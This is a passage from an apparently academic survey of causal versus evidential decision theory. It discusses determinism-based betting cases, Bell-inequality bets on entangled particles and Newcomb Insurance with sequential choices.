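- *Bet*: in the problem about the laws, she should endorse D.
- *Two-box*: in the problem about 1900, she should keep her hand down.
- *Suppositional*: some decision theory gives both verdicts by valuing each act as a weighted average of its outcomes, where the weights are her probabilities on the supposition that she does the act.

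EDT and the standard versions of CDT are all suppositional, and differ over what it means to suppose an act. Elga assumes little about this, except that supposing an act makes it certain and works the same way in both problems. The proof uses letters for the unknown weights:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

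1. If D is true and she raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have determined that she would, so H is true. If D is true and she keeps her hand down, H is false. This explains the two zeros.
2. In the problem about the laws, endorsing D is worth a, and denying it is worth d + f. By *Bet*, a is greater than d + f.
3. In the problem about 1900, raising her hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. By *Two-box*, the second is greater however small T is compared with M, so a + b is at most d.
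4. No weight is negative. So a is at most a + b, which is at most d, which is at most d + f. This contradicts step 2.

Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* raises the underlying difficulty. A causalist wants to hold the past and the laws of nature fixed, since she controls neither. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together allow only one act, so she must let one of them vary to consider any other act.

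Lewis lets the laws vary with the agent's choice, which leads to a bad choice about D. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of D and equally likely to endorse or deny it. Endorsing D has a CDT value of 0.45, because she would be right only if D is true and determines that she endorses it. Denying D has a value of 0.55, because she would be right if D is false, and also if D is true and determines that she endorses it, since D would have had to fail for her to deny it. So under this version of CDT, she denies a theory that she is 90% sure of.

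If she lets the past vary instead, she endorses D and gives up *Two-box*, since H would have been true if she had raised her hand. She also takes Bet 2 in Betting on the Past. But in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives a mirror image of that case with the same payoffs. The bets are now on whether yesterday's actual state and the laws, whatever they are, together determine that she takes the second bet. In this case, an agent who holds the laws fixed chooses the dominant bet and is certain to lose $1.

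### Beliefs that shift during deliberation

Elga doesn't say which assumption to reject. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, argues that a causalist can keep both verdicts, because the agent needn't act on the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor. The agent doesn't know what D predicts she'll do, but learns about it as she makes up her mind. In the problem about the laws, she leans toward raising her hand and becomes confident that D predicts she will. In the problem about 1900, she becomes confident that D predicts she won't.

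Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who is 75% sure that she'll stay there tonight. A very good predictor has left her $10 in Hoboken if he forecast that she'd stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he forecast that she'd go. At first, staying has an expected value of $7.50 and going has an expected value of $3.75. On a standard model of deliberation, she therefore becomes surer that she'll stay, and she stays. In a separate Newcomb problem, she has $20 in the bank if the forecast was that she'd stay, and she gets $5 for going. She starts with the same beliefs in that problem, but she decides to go.

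The shift alone doesn't seem enough to rescue *Bet*. H is about 1900, so supposing an act should leave H's probability unchanged, and Fusco accepts a constraint of this kind. In Elga's table, a + b therefore equals d in the problem about the laws, even without comparing it with the other problem. Endorsing D is worth a, which then can't exceed d + f, whatever the agent has come to believe about her choice. To reach both verdicts, she would have to suppose acts differently in the two problems. Elga considers that possibility but doesn't find it obvious how to state the rule in general.

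Suzie also loses her dollar under Fusco's theory, a version of CDT in which agents look for ratifiable options. A dominant act stays better however her beliefs shift, so she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and Bet 1 in Betting on the Past.

### Crossing out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson agree with Ahmed that Suzie should take Bet 2. In their Selective Causal Decision Theory, she excludes, for each act, any outcome that she is certain would require a violation of the laws. She then scales up the probabilities of the remaining states, separately for each act, so that they add up to one, and calculates the CDT value as usual. This leaves Bet 1 with only the loss of $1 and Bet 2 with only its gain, so she takes Bet 2. Simone compares −$10 with $0 and refuses.

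In an ordinary Newcomb problem, even a determinist doesn't know which outcomes the laws rule out, so she discards none and takes both boxes. Selective CDT therefore passes both tests. Sandgren and Williamson deny that it's really EDT, since they discard an outcome because trying to bring it about would be futile, not because the act is evidence against it.

The theory, though, crosses out only outcomes that are certain to break the laws. If Suzie is only 99% confident that the past determines her choice, no outcome meets that standard, so on a strict reading of the rule she takes Bet 1 and almost certainly loses her dollar. Sandgren and Williamson also consider crossing out any outcome that is likely enough to break the laws, but they admit that a threshold can look arbitrary, and they leave the case open.

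Kment objects with a case that adds a coin, tossed yesterday, that had a 60% chance of landing tails. P is now the proposition that the past determines that the agent keeps her hand down. If she raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. P is false if she raises her hand and true if she keeps it down, so she'd win 40% of the time with her hand up and 60% of the time with it down. But with either act she could lawfully win or lose, depending on the coin, so according to Kment she has nothing to cross out, and under selective CDT she raises her hand.

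In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Sandgren and Williamson treat the bet on the laws separately, by tying the truth of certain counterfactuals to facts about the actual world. Kment objects that this leaves them with two unrelated repairs.

### Weighing by whether the past settles the act

Kment proposes a single rule for both bets. The agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. If she is certain that those facts determine what she does, assuming that they allow an act amounts to assuming that she does it, so her valuation is the same as under EDT. If she is certain that they don't determine what she does, her valuation is the same as under CDT. If she is unsure, she averages the two valuations, weighting them by her probability that the unaffected facts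 determine her act, given that they allow the act she is evaluating.

Suzie is certain that the past determines her choice, so she values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, and avoids the loss. Under Kment's rule, the agent also endorses D in the normal version of Elga's problem, but not in every version. Suppose there's a 60% chance that a theory is true and determines that she denies it, a 10% chance that it is true and determines that she asserts it, and a 30% chance that it is false and nothing determines what she does. When she evaluates asserting the theory, she sets aside the 60%, so the theory has a probability of 10/40, or ¼. When she evaluates denying it, she sets aside the 10%, so the probability that it is false is 30/90, or ⅓. Under the rule, she should therefore deny a theory that she is 70% sure of, and Kment accepts this result.

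In Newcomb's problem, a convinced determinist takes one box under this rule, and someone certain that nothing determines her choice takes two. Kment discusses the objection that this change is too abrupt. With a 99% reliable predictor and even odds on the million, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000 to someone who thinks the past gives her choice a 99.99% chance. If she becomes certain that the past determines her choice, one-boxing is suddenly worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that, for each act, her probability for the million given that the act is possible also jumps. That's true, but this jump is the same abrupt change that the objection is about.

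The averaging causes more trouble for a causalist. Suppose the predictor is the same and the agent is equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not anything determines her choice. Kment's rule then favors one-boxing once her probability that the past determines her choice is above about 0.2%. So Suzie keeps her dollar under this rule, but hardly anyone who takes determinism seriously would take both boxes.

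## Bets on entangled particles

Betting on the Past works only against an agent who thinks the past determines her choice, but bets on quantum experiments don't require that belief. Physicists can prepare two particles, called *entangled* particles, so that measurements on them agree or disagree in a regular pattern, even when the particles are far apart. The pattern is hard to explain causally, and some critics of CDT argue that its followers will therefore bet against the pattern and lose.

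### Two devices with three settings

Mermin (2025), in *Is the Moon there when nobody looks?*, an article from 1985 that *Physics Today* has reprinted, describes the experiment using a simple apparatus. In the version that philosophers bet on, a source sends one particle to each of two devices, A and B. Each device has a switch with three settings and displays Yes or No when its particle arrives. Nothing connects the source and the devices except the particles. Over many runs, an observer finds that:

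- when the devices are on the same setting, they always display the same reading;
- when they are on different settings, they display the same reading 25% of the time;
- each device, taken alone, displays Yes half the time on every setting.

Device A displays Yes half the time whatever anyone does to B, so nobody can use the devices to send a message. The pattern shows up only when someone compares the two sets of readings.

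An obvious explanation for why the devices always agree when they are on the same setting is that the particles leave the source with matching instructions, one for each setting. "Yes, Yes, No", for example, means Yes on settings 1 and 2 and No on setting 3. There are only two possible readings for three settings, so at least two of the instructions must be the same.

| Instructions for settings 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
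|---|---|---|---|
| YYY or NNN | agree | agree | agree |
| YYN or NNY | agree | differ | differ |
| YNY or NYN | differ | agree | differ |
| NYY or YNN | differ | differ | agree |

Every row has at least one agreement. If someone picks a pair of different settings at random, independently of the instructions, the devices will agree at least one-third of the time on average, whatever mixture of instructions the source sends. In real experiments they agree only a quarter of the time. The one-third minimum is a simple version of a theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964.

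Instructions that involve chance don't help. Suppose that on some setting a particle gives device A a chance x of displaying Yes, its partner gives device B a chance y, and the devices respond independently. They agree with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals 1 only if x and y are both 1 or both 0. Since the devices always agree on the same setting, the instructions must determine each response with certainty, as in the table.

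So at least one assumption behind the one-third bound is false. The readings may be correlated in a way that the particles' earlier state doesn't explain, the reading on one device may depend on the setting of the other, or the settings may not be independent of what the particles carry. Physicists agree about the data but not about which assumption to give up.

### A ticket for thirty cents

Suppose a bookie sells a ticket for 30 cents, picks two different settings at random, and pays $1 if the readings agree. An agent whose credences obey the one-third bound values the ticket at 33 cents or more, so she buys it. The ticket pays 25 cents on average, so she loses an average of 5 cents a round, or about $50 over 1,000 rounds. To break even over those rounds, she would need 300 agreements. She can expect about 250, and the chance of getting 300 or more is less than one in a thousand.

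However, a follower of CDT who knows the record won't have those credences. Buying the ticket doesn't influence the readings and isn't evidence about them, so under both CDT and EDT she uses her ordinary probability of 25% and declines.

The bookie does better if he lets her set both switches herself, because the settings are then part of her act. Suppose she believes that the particles carry instructions and that the source tends to send instructions suited to the settings she will choose. Under CDT, the weight she gives each set of instructions can't depend on which settings she is considering. The table shows that her probabilities of agreement for the three pairs of settings then add up to at least 1, so she must give at least one pair a probability of one-third or more. She chooses that pair, pays 30 cents, and gets back 25 cents on average.

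Deliberation makes her want to change the settings, but she still wants a ticket. As she becomes sure that she will choose settings 1 and 2, she becomes 75% confident that the instructions for those settings differ. If they differ, the instruction for setting 3 must match one of them. Her probabilities of agreement for the other two pairs therefore add up to at least 75%, so one of them is at least 37.5%.

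She escapes if she can set the switches before deciding about the ticket. By then she has learned from the settings that the instructions probably differ, so she values the ticket at 25 cents. To prevent this, the bookie must sell her the ticket before she sets the switches, or sell her the ticket and settings as a package.

### Cavalcanti's marble boxes

Cavalcanti argues that the trouble is built into CDT's formula. Physicists use the term *hidden variables* for unobserved facts that would fix the results of measurements, or at least their chances. In a *local* hidden-variable theory, no influence travels faster than light. If Alice makes measurement A and Bob makes measurement B far away, the probability that they get results a and b is

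Σ P(λ) × P(a | A, λ) × P(b | B, λ)

where λ is the hidden state. The term P(λ) is the same whatever they measure, and each result depends only on the local measurement and the hidden state. CDT's states play the same part, since the agent gives them the same weights whatever she does, and they screen off her act from everything she can't affect. Cavalcanti gets the same formula for CDT with K in place of λ. He concludes that Bell's limits on local hidden-variable theories also limit the probabilities that a follower of CDT can act on.

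He illustrates this with a game show. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, and the host, Bob, has a matching row in Brisbane. Each box has a red button and a green button. The first press releases a marble of that colour with +1 or −1 printed on it, and later presses do nothing. Alice chooses which button to press on each of her boxes, while her friend Charlie presses buttons at random on Bob's. Bob multiplies the two numbers from each pair of matching boxes, averages the products for each combination of colours, and calculates

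F = red-red + red-green + green-red − green-green

with Alice's colour first. If F is above 2.8, Alice wins $1,000,000. Otherwise she gets nothing. She can also refuse to play and take $1,000.

Bob explains that each box already contains a red and a green marble with numbers on them. The mechanism that printed the numbers somehow predicted which buttons Alice and Charlie would press. Nobody can check this, because opening a box destroys the marbles. Alice has often watched the show and knows that almost everyone who plays wins the million.

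Call the numbers on the marbles in one of her boxes a₁ (red) and a₂ (green), and those in the matching box b₁ and b₂. For that pair of boxes, the sum in Bob's formula is

a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − a₂b₂ = a₁(b₁ + b₂) + a₂(b₁ − b₂)

If b₁ and b₂ are equal, only the part with a₁ is left, and if they are opposite, only the part with a₂ is left. Either way, the total is 2 or −2. So if the numbers are independent of the buttons, F can't be above 2 on average. In practice it is about 2.83. Alice reasons that she can't change the numbers, and that under CDT she mustn't treat her button presses as signs of them. She therefore expects F to be at most 2 and takes the $1,000.

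Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, object that Cavalcanti has miscalculated what CDT recommends. (EPR stands for Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, who drew attention to the puzzle of entanglement in 1935.) Only Alice's presses are her acts. Charlie's are part of the state of the world, and she can follow CDT while believing that the numbers are correlated with them. With that correlation alone, F could be as high as 4, so the limit of 2 doesn't follow. For example, both of Alice's marbles might match Charlie's whenever he presses red, and whenever he presses green, her red marble might match his while her green one is the opposite of his.

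Alice also seems to have a way to win. Suppose she tosses a coin for each box, writes down the list of colours, and thinks there is a 1% chance that she will follow it. If she is going to follow it, the mechanism has predicted that. So she gives at least a 1% probability to the numbers suiting her list, and following it has a CDT value of about $10,000, compared with $1,000 for refusing. This value rises as she becomes more likely to follow the list.

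Cavalcanti has another version, Newcomb's problem with more boxes, in which this wouldn't work. Alice may take one of a million closed boxes, and she may also take an open box with $1,000 in it. If the predictor foresaw that she would take only a closed box, he put $1 million in that box. If he foresaw that she would take the open box too, he put the $1 million in a closed box at random. Once Alice is sure that she'll take only box 3679, she would do $1,000 better by taking the open box as well. But if she settles on taking both, the $1 million could be in any of the closed boxes.

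### From the game show to the laboratory

Physicists can play the marble game with entangled particles, using two kinds of measurement in place of the buttons. Quantum mechanics allows F to be as high as 2√2, or about 2.83. Cavalcanti calls this the Bell game and considers four accounts of why it works:

- *Acausal correlation*: the results are correlated, but no causal connection explains it.
- *Nonlocal causation*: an influence passes between the distant particles, as in Bohmian mechanics.
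- *Superdeterminism*: the hidden state of the particles is correlated with the experimenters' choices, as in Bob's story.
- *Retrocausality*: the experimenters' choices influence the past.

A causalist can use the quantum probabilities if there is nonlocal causation or retrocausality, because her choice then makes a causal difference, but she can't if superdeterminism is true. Cavalcanti thinks she also can't use them if the correlations are acausal. Ahmed and Caulton say he gives no good argument for this, and they try to supply one.

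They divide the possible explanations of the experiment into eight hypotheses and argue that three of them pose problems for CDT. On the first, the particles' earlier state is correlated with the settings. On the second, the readings are correlated in a way that the particles' earlier state doesn't explain. On the third, the reading on one device is correlated with the setting of the other. On all three, the correlation isn't causal.

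In their simplest bet, both devices have the same setting, and a ticket costs 90 cents and pays $1 if the readings agree. An agent who follows EDT buys the ticket because the readings always agree. The authors argue that an agent who follows CDT may have to treat the readings as independent, since neither causes the other. If each reading has a 50% chance of being Yes, she then values the ticket at only 50 cents and turns down a certain gain of 10 cents.

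A causalist may well insist that agreement is certain here. Ahmed and Caulton propose another bet, in which she picks a pair of different settings and bets on whether the readings will agree.

| | Readings agree | Readings differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on agreement | $2 | $0 |
| Bet on difference | $0 | $1 |

On average, betting on agreement pays 50 cents and betting on difference pays 75 cents, so an evidentialist bets on difference. To work out what a causalist does, Ahmed and Caulton use a version of CDT in which the states are hypotheses about the chances of the outcomes given each act. They make these assumptions about the chances:

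- which bet she makes has no bearing on the readings, given the settings;
- given the settings, the chance of a reading on one device doesn't depend on the reading on the other;
- given its own setting, the chance of a reading on one device doesn't depend on the setting of the other.

Given that the particles are certain to agree at the same setting, these assumptions make every chance 0 or 1, so each state amounts to a set of instructions. If the instructions for settings 1 and 2 differ, the instruction for 3 matches one of them. So whenever a bet on difference at 1 and 2 wins, either the bet on agreement at 1 and 3 or the one at 2 and 3 pays $2. The CDT values of these two agreement bets therefore add up to at least twice the value of the bet on difference, so at least one of them is worth at least as much as the bet on difference. The same is true for any other bet on difference. CDT therefore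 always permits some bet on agreement, and if the prize for agreement is $2.10 instead of $2, it requires one.

Ahmed has publicly challenged causalists who accept that the devices are causally independent to play this game against him. He expects to gain a dollar every four runs. A causalist could take up the challenge and bet on difference whenever CDT leaves her with a tie, but the extra ten cents would remove that option.

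The timing of the bet matters, as it did with the ticket. Ahmed and Caulton suggest that one could guarantee their assumption about the bet by having the agent choose it after the run but before she sees the readings. She then seems to avoid the problem, because the settings are known by that point and she has evidence that readings on different settings agree a quarter of the time, so under CDT she bets that they differ.

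### How much doubt is enough

Few people fully believe in superdeterminism, which requires the particles and the experimenters' choices to be correlated as if by conspiracy. But Cavalcanti argues, as do Ahmed and Caulton, that any credence above zero in such a hypothesis causes problems for a follower of CDT.

Cavalcanti calls this credence ε. Alice's causal expectation for F in the Bell game is then at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε), which is always below 2.83. He suggests that Bob can set the winning threshold between this bound and 2.83, and that with enough particles the actual result will reliably exceed it. But Alice cares about her chance of winning, not the average of F. If ε is 1%, she is 99% confident that she can count on the quantum result, so playing has a CDT value of about $990,000 and she plays. To make her refuse, Bob must also raise the safe payment, for instance to $995,000. By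 refusing, she gives up an almost certain extra $5,000.

The ticket on agreement shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Suppose the agent has 1% credence that the source matches its instructions to her settings, and otherwise accepts the quantum probabilities. For at least one pair of settings, her causal probability of agreement is at least 0.99 × ¼ + 0.01 × ⅓, or about 25.083%. A ticket that pays $1,000 is therefore worth at least $250.83 to her. She will pay $250.50 for it and lose 50 cents a round on average. The bookie can profit this way from any credence above zero, but the smaller it is, the less he can be sure of making.

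Cavalcanti considers the objection that we can ignore far-fetched hypotheses, such as that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. He replies that we ignore that one because it is no more likely than the hypothesis that *not* drinking the tea will destroy it, so the two cancel out. Superdeterminism has more in its favour, because it explains the data without any influence that travels faster than light or backwards in time.

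He also argues that the agent can't learn from her losses, because the rival accounts predict the same results and so losing doesn't change her credences in them. Physicists have since disputed that. Daley, Resch and Spekkens (2024), in *Reply to “Comment on ‘Experimentally adjudicating between different causal accounts of Bell-inequality*, defend their experiment, which compared the predictive power of causal accounts, including a class of superdeterministic models. If such comparisons are sound, evidence can lower the agent's credence in some of the troublesome hypotheses, though not to zero.

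Ahmed and Caulton concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of the world, produces the conflict. But an agent who is 99% confident of many worlds still faces the conflict if they give the remaining 1% to a hypothesis that does produce it.

A causalist can also accept the losses and repeat Lewis's remark about riches reserved for the irrational. Cavalcanti points out the strange consequence that followers of CDT would then demand different odds in the Bell game, depending on how likely they found each causal account. Their bets would reveal their opinions on metaphysical questions that they might have thought made no practical difference.

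### Which chances a causalist should use

In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017) argue that they do not. In their view, CDT tells an agent to set her probability that an outcome would occur if she did an act equal to the chance of that outcome given the act. Decades of experiments have shown what those chances are. If she set the devices to 1 and 2, the readings would have a 25% chance of agreeing, so she should bet that they will differ.

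They also argue that Ahmed and Caulton's assumptions contradict the hypotheses they are meant to test. Someone who thinks the two readings are correlated without a cause rejects the assumption that the chance of one is independent of the other, and someone who thinks a reading is correlated with the distant setting rejects the assumption that it isn't. An evidentialist who accepted all the assumptions about chances would also bet against the evidence, so the assumptions are at fault, not CDT.

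Ahmed and Caulton anticipate part of this in a footnote. They admit that, on their assumptions, the chances must obey a Bell inequality, which is a limit like the one-third bound. But they say this is consistent with the data if the chances vary from run to run and don't match long-run frequencies. They say the same of the correlation between choice and prediction in Newcomb's problem.

Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's theorem already allows the chances to vary. If the chances obey the one-third bound in every run, their average obeys it too, provided that the runs with each pair of settings are a fair sample of all the runs. The frequencies can violate the bound only if the chances are correlated with the settings. This argument seems decisive against two of the three hypotheses. Superdeterminists believe in such a conspiracy between chances and settings, and a physicist who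 accepts a brute correlation between distant readings usually does so to avoid it.

In *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, Schwarz reaches a similar diagnosis. He says that Ahmed's assumptions about chance are exactly those that Bell refuted, and that Ahmed makes them because he thinks a causalist's chances should measure causal influence. Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance does that. Suppose both switches are on 3 and the run is over, but you haven't been told the result. You can now buy a ticket that pays if the readings agree. Buying it has no influence on the readings, so on Ahmed's approach the chance of agreement might be ½ if you buy and ½ if you don't, and therefore ½ overall. But the devices are already displaying the same reading, as they had to. Schwarz would rather ask what the chance of agreement would be if you did each act, and use the chances of quantum physics.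 CDT then gives the right answer in both of Ahmed and Caulton's bets.

### Whether the theory is still causal

The dispute is over whether a causalist may use a correlation that is lawlike but not causal. Koberinski and colleagues say she may. They think that people have read too much into the name "causal decision theory", which Lewis made popular, and that what matters is whether one thing physically depends on another. Ahmed and Caulton warn against stretching the word "cause" to cover every lawlike connection. They quote the philosopher Federico Laudisa's remark that this amounts to saying that "connected events are connected".

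The permission can't cover every lawlike correlation. Suzie's bet is also correlated by law with yesterday's state of the world, and if she could use that correlation, she would take Bet 2. Koberinski and colleagues point out that an ordinary common cause, such as the gene in Fred's case, screens off the correlation it produces, whereas no common cause screens off the correlation between the readings. This difference might help limit the permission. On this view, a causalist should ignore a correlation only if something earlier accounts for it.

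She may not even need that rule for the hypothesis that the readings are correlated only with each other. Ahmed and Caulton grant that each device's setting influences its own reading. An agent who sets both switches therefore influences both readings, and she needs the chance of each combination of readings to value her act. Her act isn't a mere sign of anything just because these two effects of it are correlated without a cause. She is still asking what her act would bring about, which she isn't doing when she takes one box because that is a sign of a million dollars.

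The theory is harder to keep causal if the reading on A depends on the setting of B. Causalists usually assume that a choice makes no difference to anything outside its *future light cone*, the region that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) drops that assumption and lets the agent suppose that distant or even past events would have been different if she had chosen differently. But if she can suppose that about the past, it is hard to see why she should hold the prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem. Cavalcanti notes that Horgan defended one-boxing in this way.

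None of these replies helps an agent who believes in superdeterminism. She believes that the particles have their instructions before she touches the switches, and that her choice of settings is only a sign of what those instructions are. Koberinski and colleagues reply that another theorem, due to Bell, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker, rules out the kind of instructions Ahmed and Caulton describe. But instructions that are correlated with the chosen settings can reproduce all the readings in this experiment. If she is about to choose 1 and 2, the source only needs to send instructions that agree on 1 and 2 a quarter of the time.

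For this agent, the ticket is a Newcomb problem with the particle source as the predictor, except that she can decline it. Her loss of 5 cents a round is voluntary by Oesterheld and Conitzer's test.

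## Newcomb's problem followed by a bet on the prediction

In most of the cases so far, the agent effectively makes a single choice. Ahmed introduces a case with two choices, Newcomb Insurance, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) and uses it to attack the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Before anyone opens it, she must bet on the forecast. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it wasn't. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 if it was and loses $25 if it wasn't. She knows all this from the start and is almost certain that the forecast is right.

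| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Since the transparent box is empty, she collects the same amount from the boxes whether she takes one box or both. Her first choice matters only because it makes the prediction right or wrong, and so affects the outcome of the bet.

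A sophisticated agent works backwards from the bet. If r is her probability that the forecast was right, betting "right" is worth 25r − 75(1 − r), or 100r − 75 dollars, and betting "wrong" is worth 75 − 100r dollars. She bets "right" whenever r is above 0.75, and since r is close to 1, she expects to bet "right". She then decides which boxes to take with that in mind. Let q be her probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing.

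CDT value of one-boxing = 125q − 75(1 − q) = 200q − 75

CDT value of two-boxing = 25q + 25(1 − q) = 25

One-boxing is better if q is above ½, and two-boxing is better if q is below ½. Both are ratifiable, because each looks better to her when she is sure she'll choose it. If she is sure she'll one-box, she expects about $125 and thinks two-boxing would have paid $25. If she is sure she'll two-box, she expects $25 and thinks one-boxing would have lost her about $75. So CDT allows her to take one box or two, but she bets "right" either way.

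Each of these plans pays $50 less in both columns than some other plan. One-boxing and betting "right" does worse than two-boxing and betting "wrong". If she two-boxes and bets "right", she gets $25 whatever the forecast, when she could have had a certain $75 by one-boxing and betting "wrong".

An evidentialist also follows a dominated plan here. With a 90% reliable forecast, the four plans have EDT values of $105, $75, $25 and −$5, in the order of the table, so she one-boxes and bets "right". Two-boxing and betting "wrong" would have paid her $50 more. Unlike the causalist, however, she never accepted that an act is irrational if another does better in every state.

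### From single choices to sequences

Causalists often defend two-boxing in the original problem because it is certain to pay $1,000 more. According to Weirich's (2015) review of Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed takes this argument to rest on a "could-have-done-better" principle, under which an option is irrational if you know that it makes you worse off, given your situation, than some identifiable alternative would have. The principle doesn't rule out buying a losing lottery ticket, because even if you know that another ticket would have won, you couldn't have said which one.

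Ahmed then extends the principle to sequences of choices, so that a sequence is irrational if you know that it makes you worse off, given your situation, than some identifiable alternative sequence would have. He argues that anyone who accepts the principle for single choices must accept it for sequences too. In Newcomb Insurance, a follower of CDT violates the sequential principle whatever she chooses. Ahmed concludes that the principle for single choices is "completely unmotivated", at least for a causalist, and that she can't use it to defend two-boxing.

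Ahmed's argument succeeds if causalists have to give up the principle that made two-boxing look obvious, even though it doesn't show that one-boxing is right. Evidentialists don't rely on either principle.

In Newcomb's problem, the causalist can reply that the people who end up richer had more money in front of them. She can't say that here, because the better sequence of choices starts from the same boxes and the same prediction. Her only reply is to deny that sequences should be treated the same way as single choices.

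### One choice at a time

Schwarz denies it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. He thinks the principle for single choices is attractive because an agent should make the most of her present situation, and that includes only what she can control now. While she is choosing boxes, she can only predict how she will bet, as she would predict someone else's act.

For a group of people, the sequential principle is plainly false. When two players both act selfishly in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each would have been better off if neither had, but neither could have brought that about alone, so the worse outcome doesn't count against either player's choice. Weirich similarly answers that an agent directly controls each option when she faces it, but controls a sequence only indirectly.

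The payoffs in the table are consistent with this reply. Suppose the predictor forecast one-boxing, and she one-boxes and bets "right", which gets her $125. She would get $25 if she changed only the number of boxes, and $75 if she changed only the bet. She would have to change both to get $175, but she never makes both choices at once.

The comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma has the same weakness as the one with Gallow's villagers, since the agent's earlier and later selves want the same thing. They can still disagree about how to achieve it. *An argument against causal decision theory* shows this with a harsher variant that Spencer calls Ahmed's Insurance. The transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and a $50 debt otherwise. The bets are the same. Whatever the forecast was, two-boxing and betting "right" loses $15, while one-boxing and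 betting "wrong" gains $25.

Suppose she starts out thinking both forecasts equally likely. She knows that she'll bet "right", so one-boxing has a CDT value of −$25 and two-boxing a value of −$15. She two-boxes and loses $15 for certain. Deliberating longer wouldn't help, because the more she leans towards two-boxing, the more likely the debt becomes and the worse one-boxing looks.

Spencer treats the agent's earlier and later selves as two players. The first number in each cell below is the sequence's value to the earlier self, given her even odds. The second is its value to the later self, who knows how many boxes she took and thinks the prediction is 90% likely to be right.

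| | Later self bets "right" | Later self bets "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self one-boxes | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier self two-boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier self does better by two-boxing whatever the later self does, and the later self does better by betting "right" whatever the earlier self did, so the two selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Spencer rejects CDT on other grounds, but he finds both choices rational here and doesn't think that a loss of this kind refutes the theory.

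The selves disagree only because the later one has more evidence. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed faults CDT for having her ignore the evidence from her act when she chooses it but use that evidence in her next decision. He blames this on the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts, from which they can't see or needn't consider connections that are plain to an observer.

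### When she learns nothing between the choices

If the agent has finished deliberating before she acts, evidence can't explain the trouble in Newcomb Insurance. Suppose she is already sure that she'll one-box. Then she is already almost sure that the predictor predicted this, and she learns nothing from taking the box. Schwarz raises this difficulty for his own reply. Between choosing a box and betting, her desires and her beliefs about the world stay the same. Only her belief about what time it is changes, and that doesn't seem to matter to either choice.

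So she might as well make both choices at once. But then she is choosing among the four plans in the table, and both plans in which she bets "right" are dominated. CDT seems to give opposite advice about the bet depending on whether we describe her as making one choice or two.

Schwarz answers that the two descriptions fit different situations. If the acts are simultaneous, she controls both, and the table of plans describes her decision. If one comes after the other, the table overstates her control. He also denies that she'll regret her first choice when she comes to bet. Taking both boxes and then betting "wrong" would make her $175, but if she had taken both boxes, she would still be betting "right" and would make only $25.

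This is consistent, but it means that the right bet can depend on whether she places it together with her choice of boxes or a second later, even though she wants and believes the same things at both times. The better plan requires her to make a later bet that CDT then counts as wrong, and the only obstacle is that she will follow CDT when the time comes.

Gallow points out that some philosophers think a rational agent should form the best plan and then, other things being equal, stick to it. Both causalists and evidentialists can accept this view, and those who do avoid the objection. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, a follower of CDT who doesn't accept it treats her own later choice like any other random variable in her environment. In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) calls the difference between how causalists value present and future acts awkward, and suggests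 a version of CDT that removes this difference.

### The power to choose a whole plan

It isn't obvious what a follower of CDT would do if she could choose a whole plan. Only two plans are undominated, and neither is ratifiable. If she settles on two-boxing and betting "wrong", the predictor has probably forecast two-boxing, so one-boxing and betting "wrong" would pay her $100 more. If she settles on that plan instead, he has probably forecast one-boxing, so switching back to two-boxing would pay her $100 more.

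She therefore stays undecided, and what happens next depends on how much the predictor can foresee. Schwarz first supposes that the predictor can foresee her indecision but not her final choice. The only equilibrium is then an even split between the two plans in which she bets "wrong". Since the forecast is no better than a guess, she expects $75.

Schwarz says that if the predictor can also foresee her final act, the only equilibrium is an even split between the two plans in which she bets "right", although both are dominated. She then gets $125 or $25 with equal probability, which also averages $75. But this is an equilibrium only because Schwarz values the undecided state as a whole, including the predictor's success in foreseeing how it ends. By the ordinary CDT formula, an evenly split agent values each of those two plans at $25 and each plan with a bet on "wrong" at $75, so she would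 have a reason to move away from the even split.

But if she makes the choices separately, she can settle on one-boxing and betting "right", which gets her about $125. Schwarz favours best-equilibrium CDT, a version of CDT that requires her to do so because this is the best equilibrium open to her.

The contrast is clearest when the agent can also toss a coin. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds a third option at the first stage, which is to let a fair coin decide how many boxes she takes. The predictor infallibly foresees whether she'll one-box, two-box or toss, but not how the coin will land. This adds two rows to the table, with averages over the two results of the toss.

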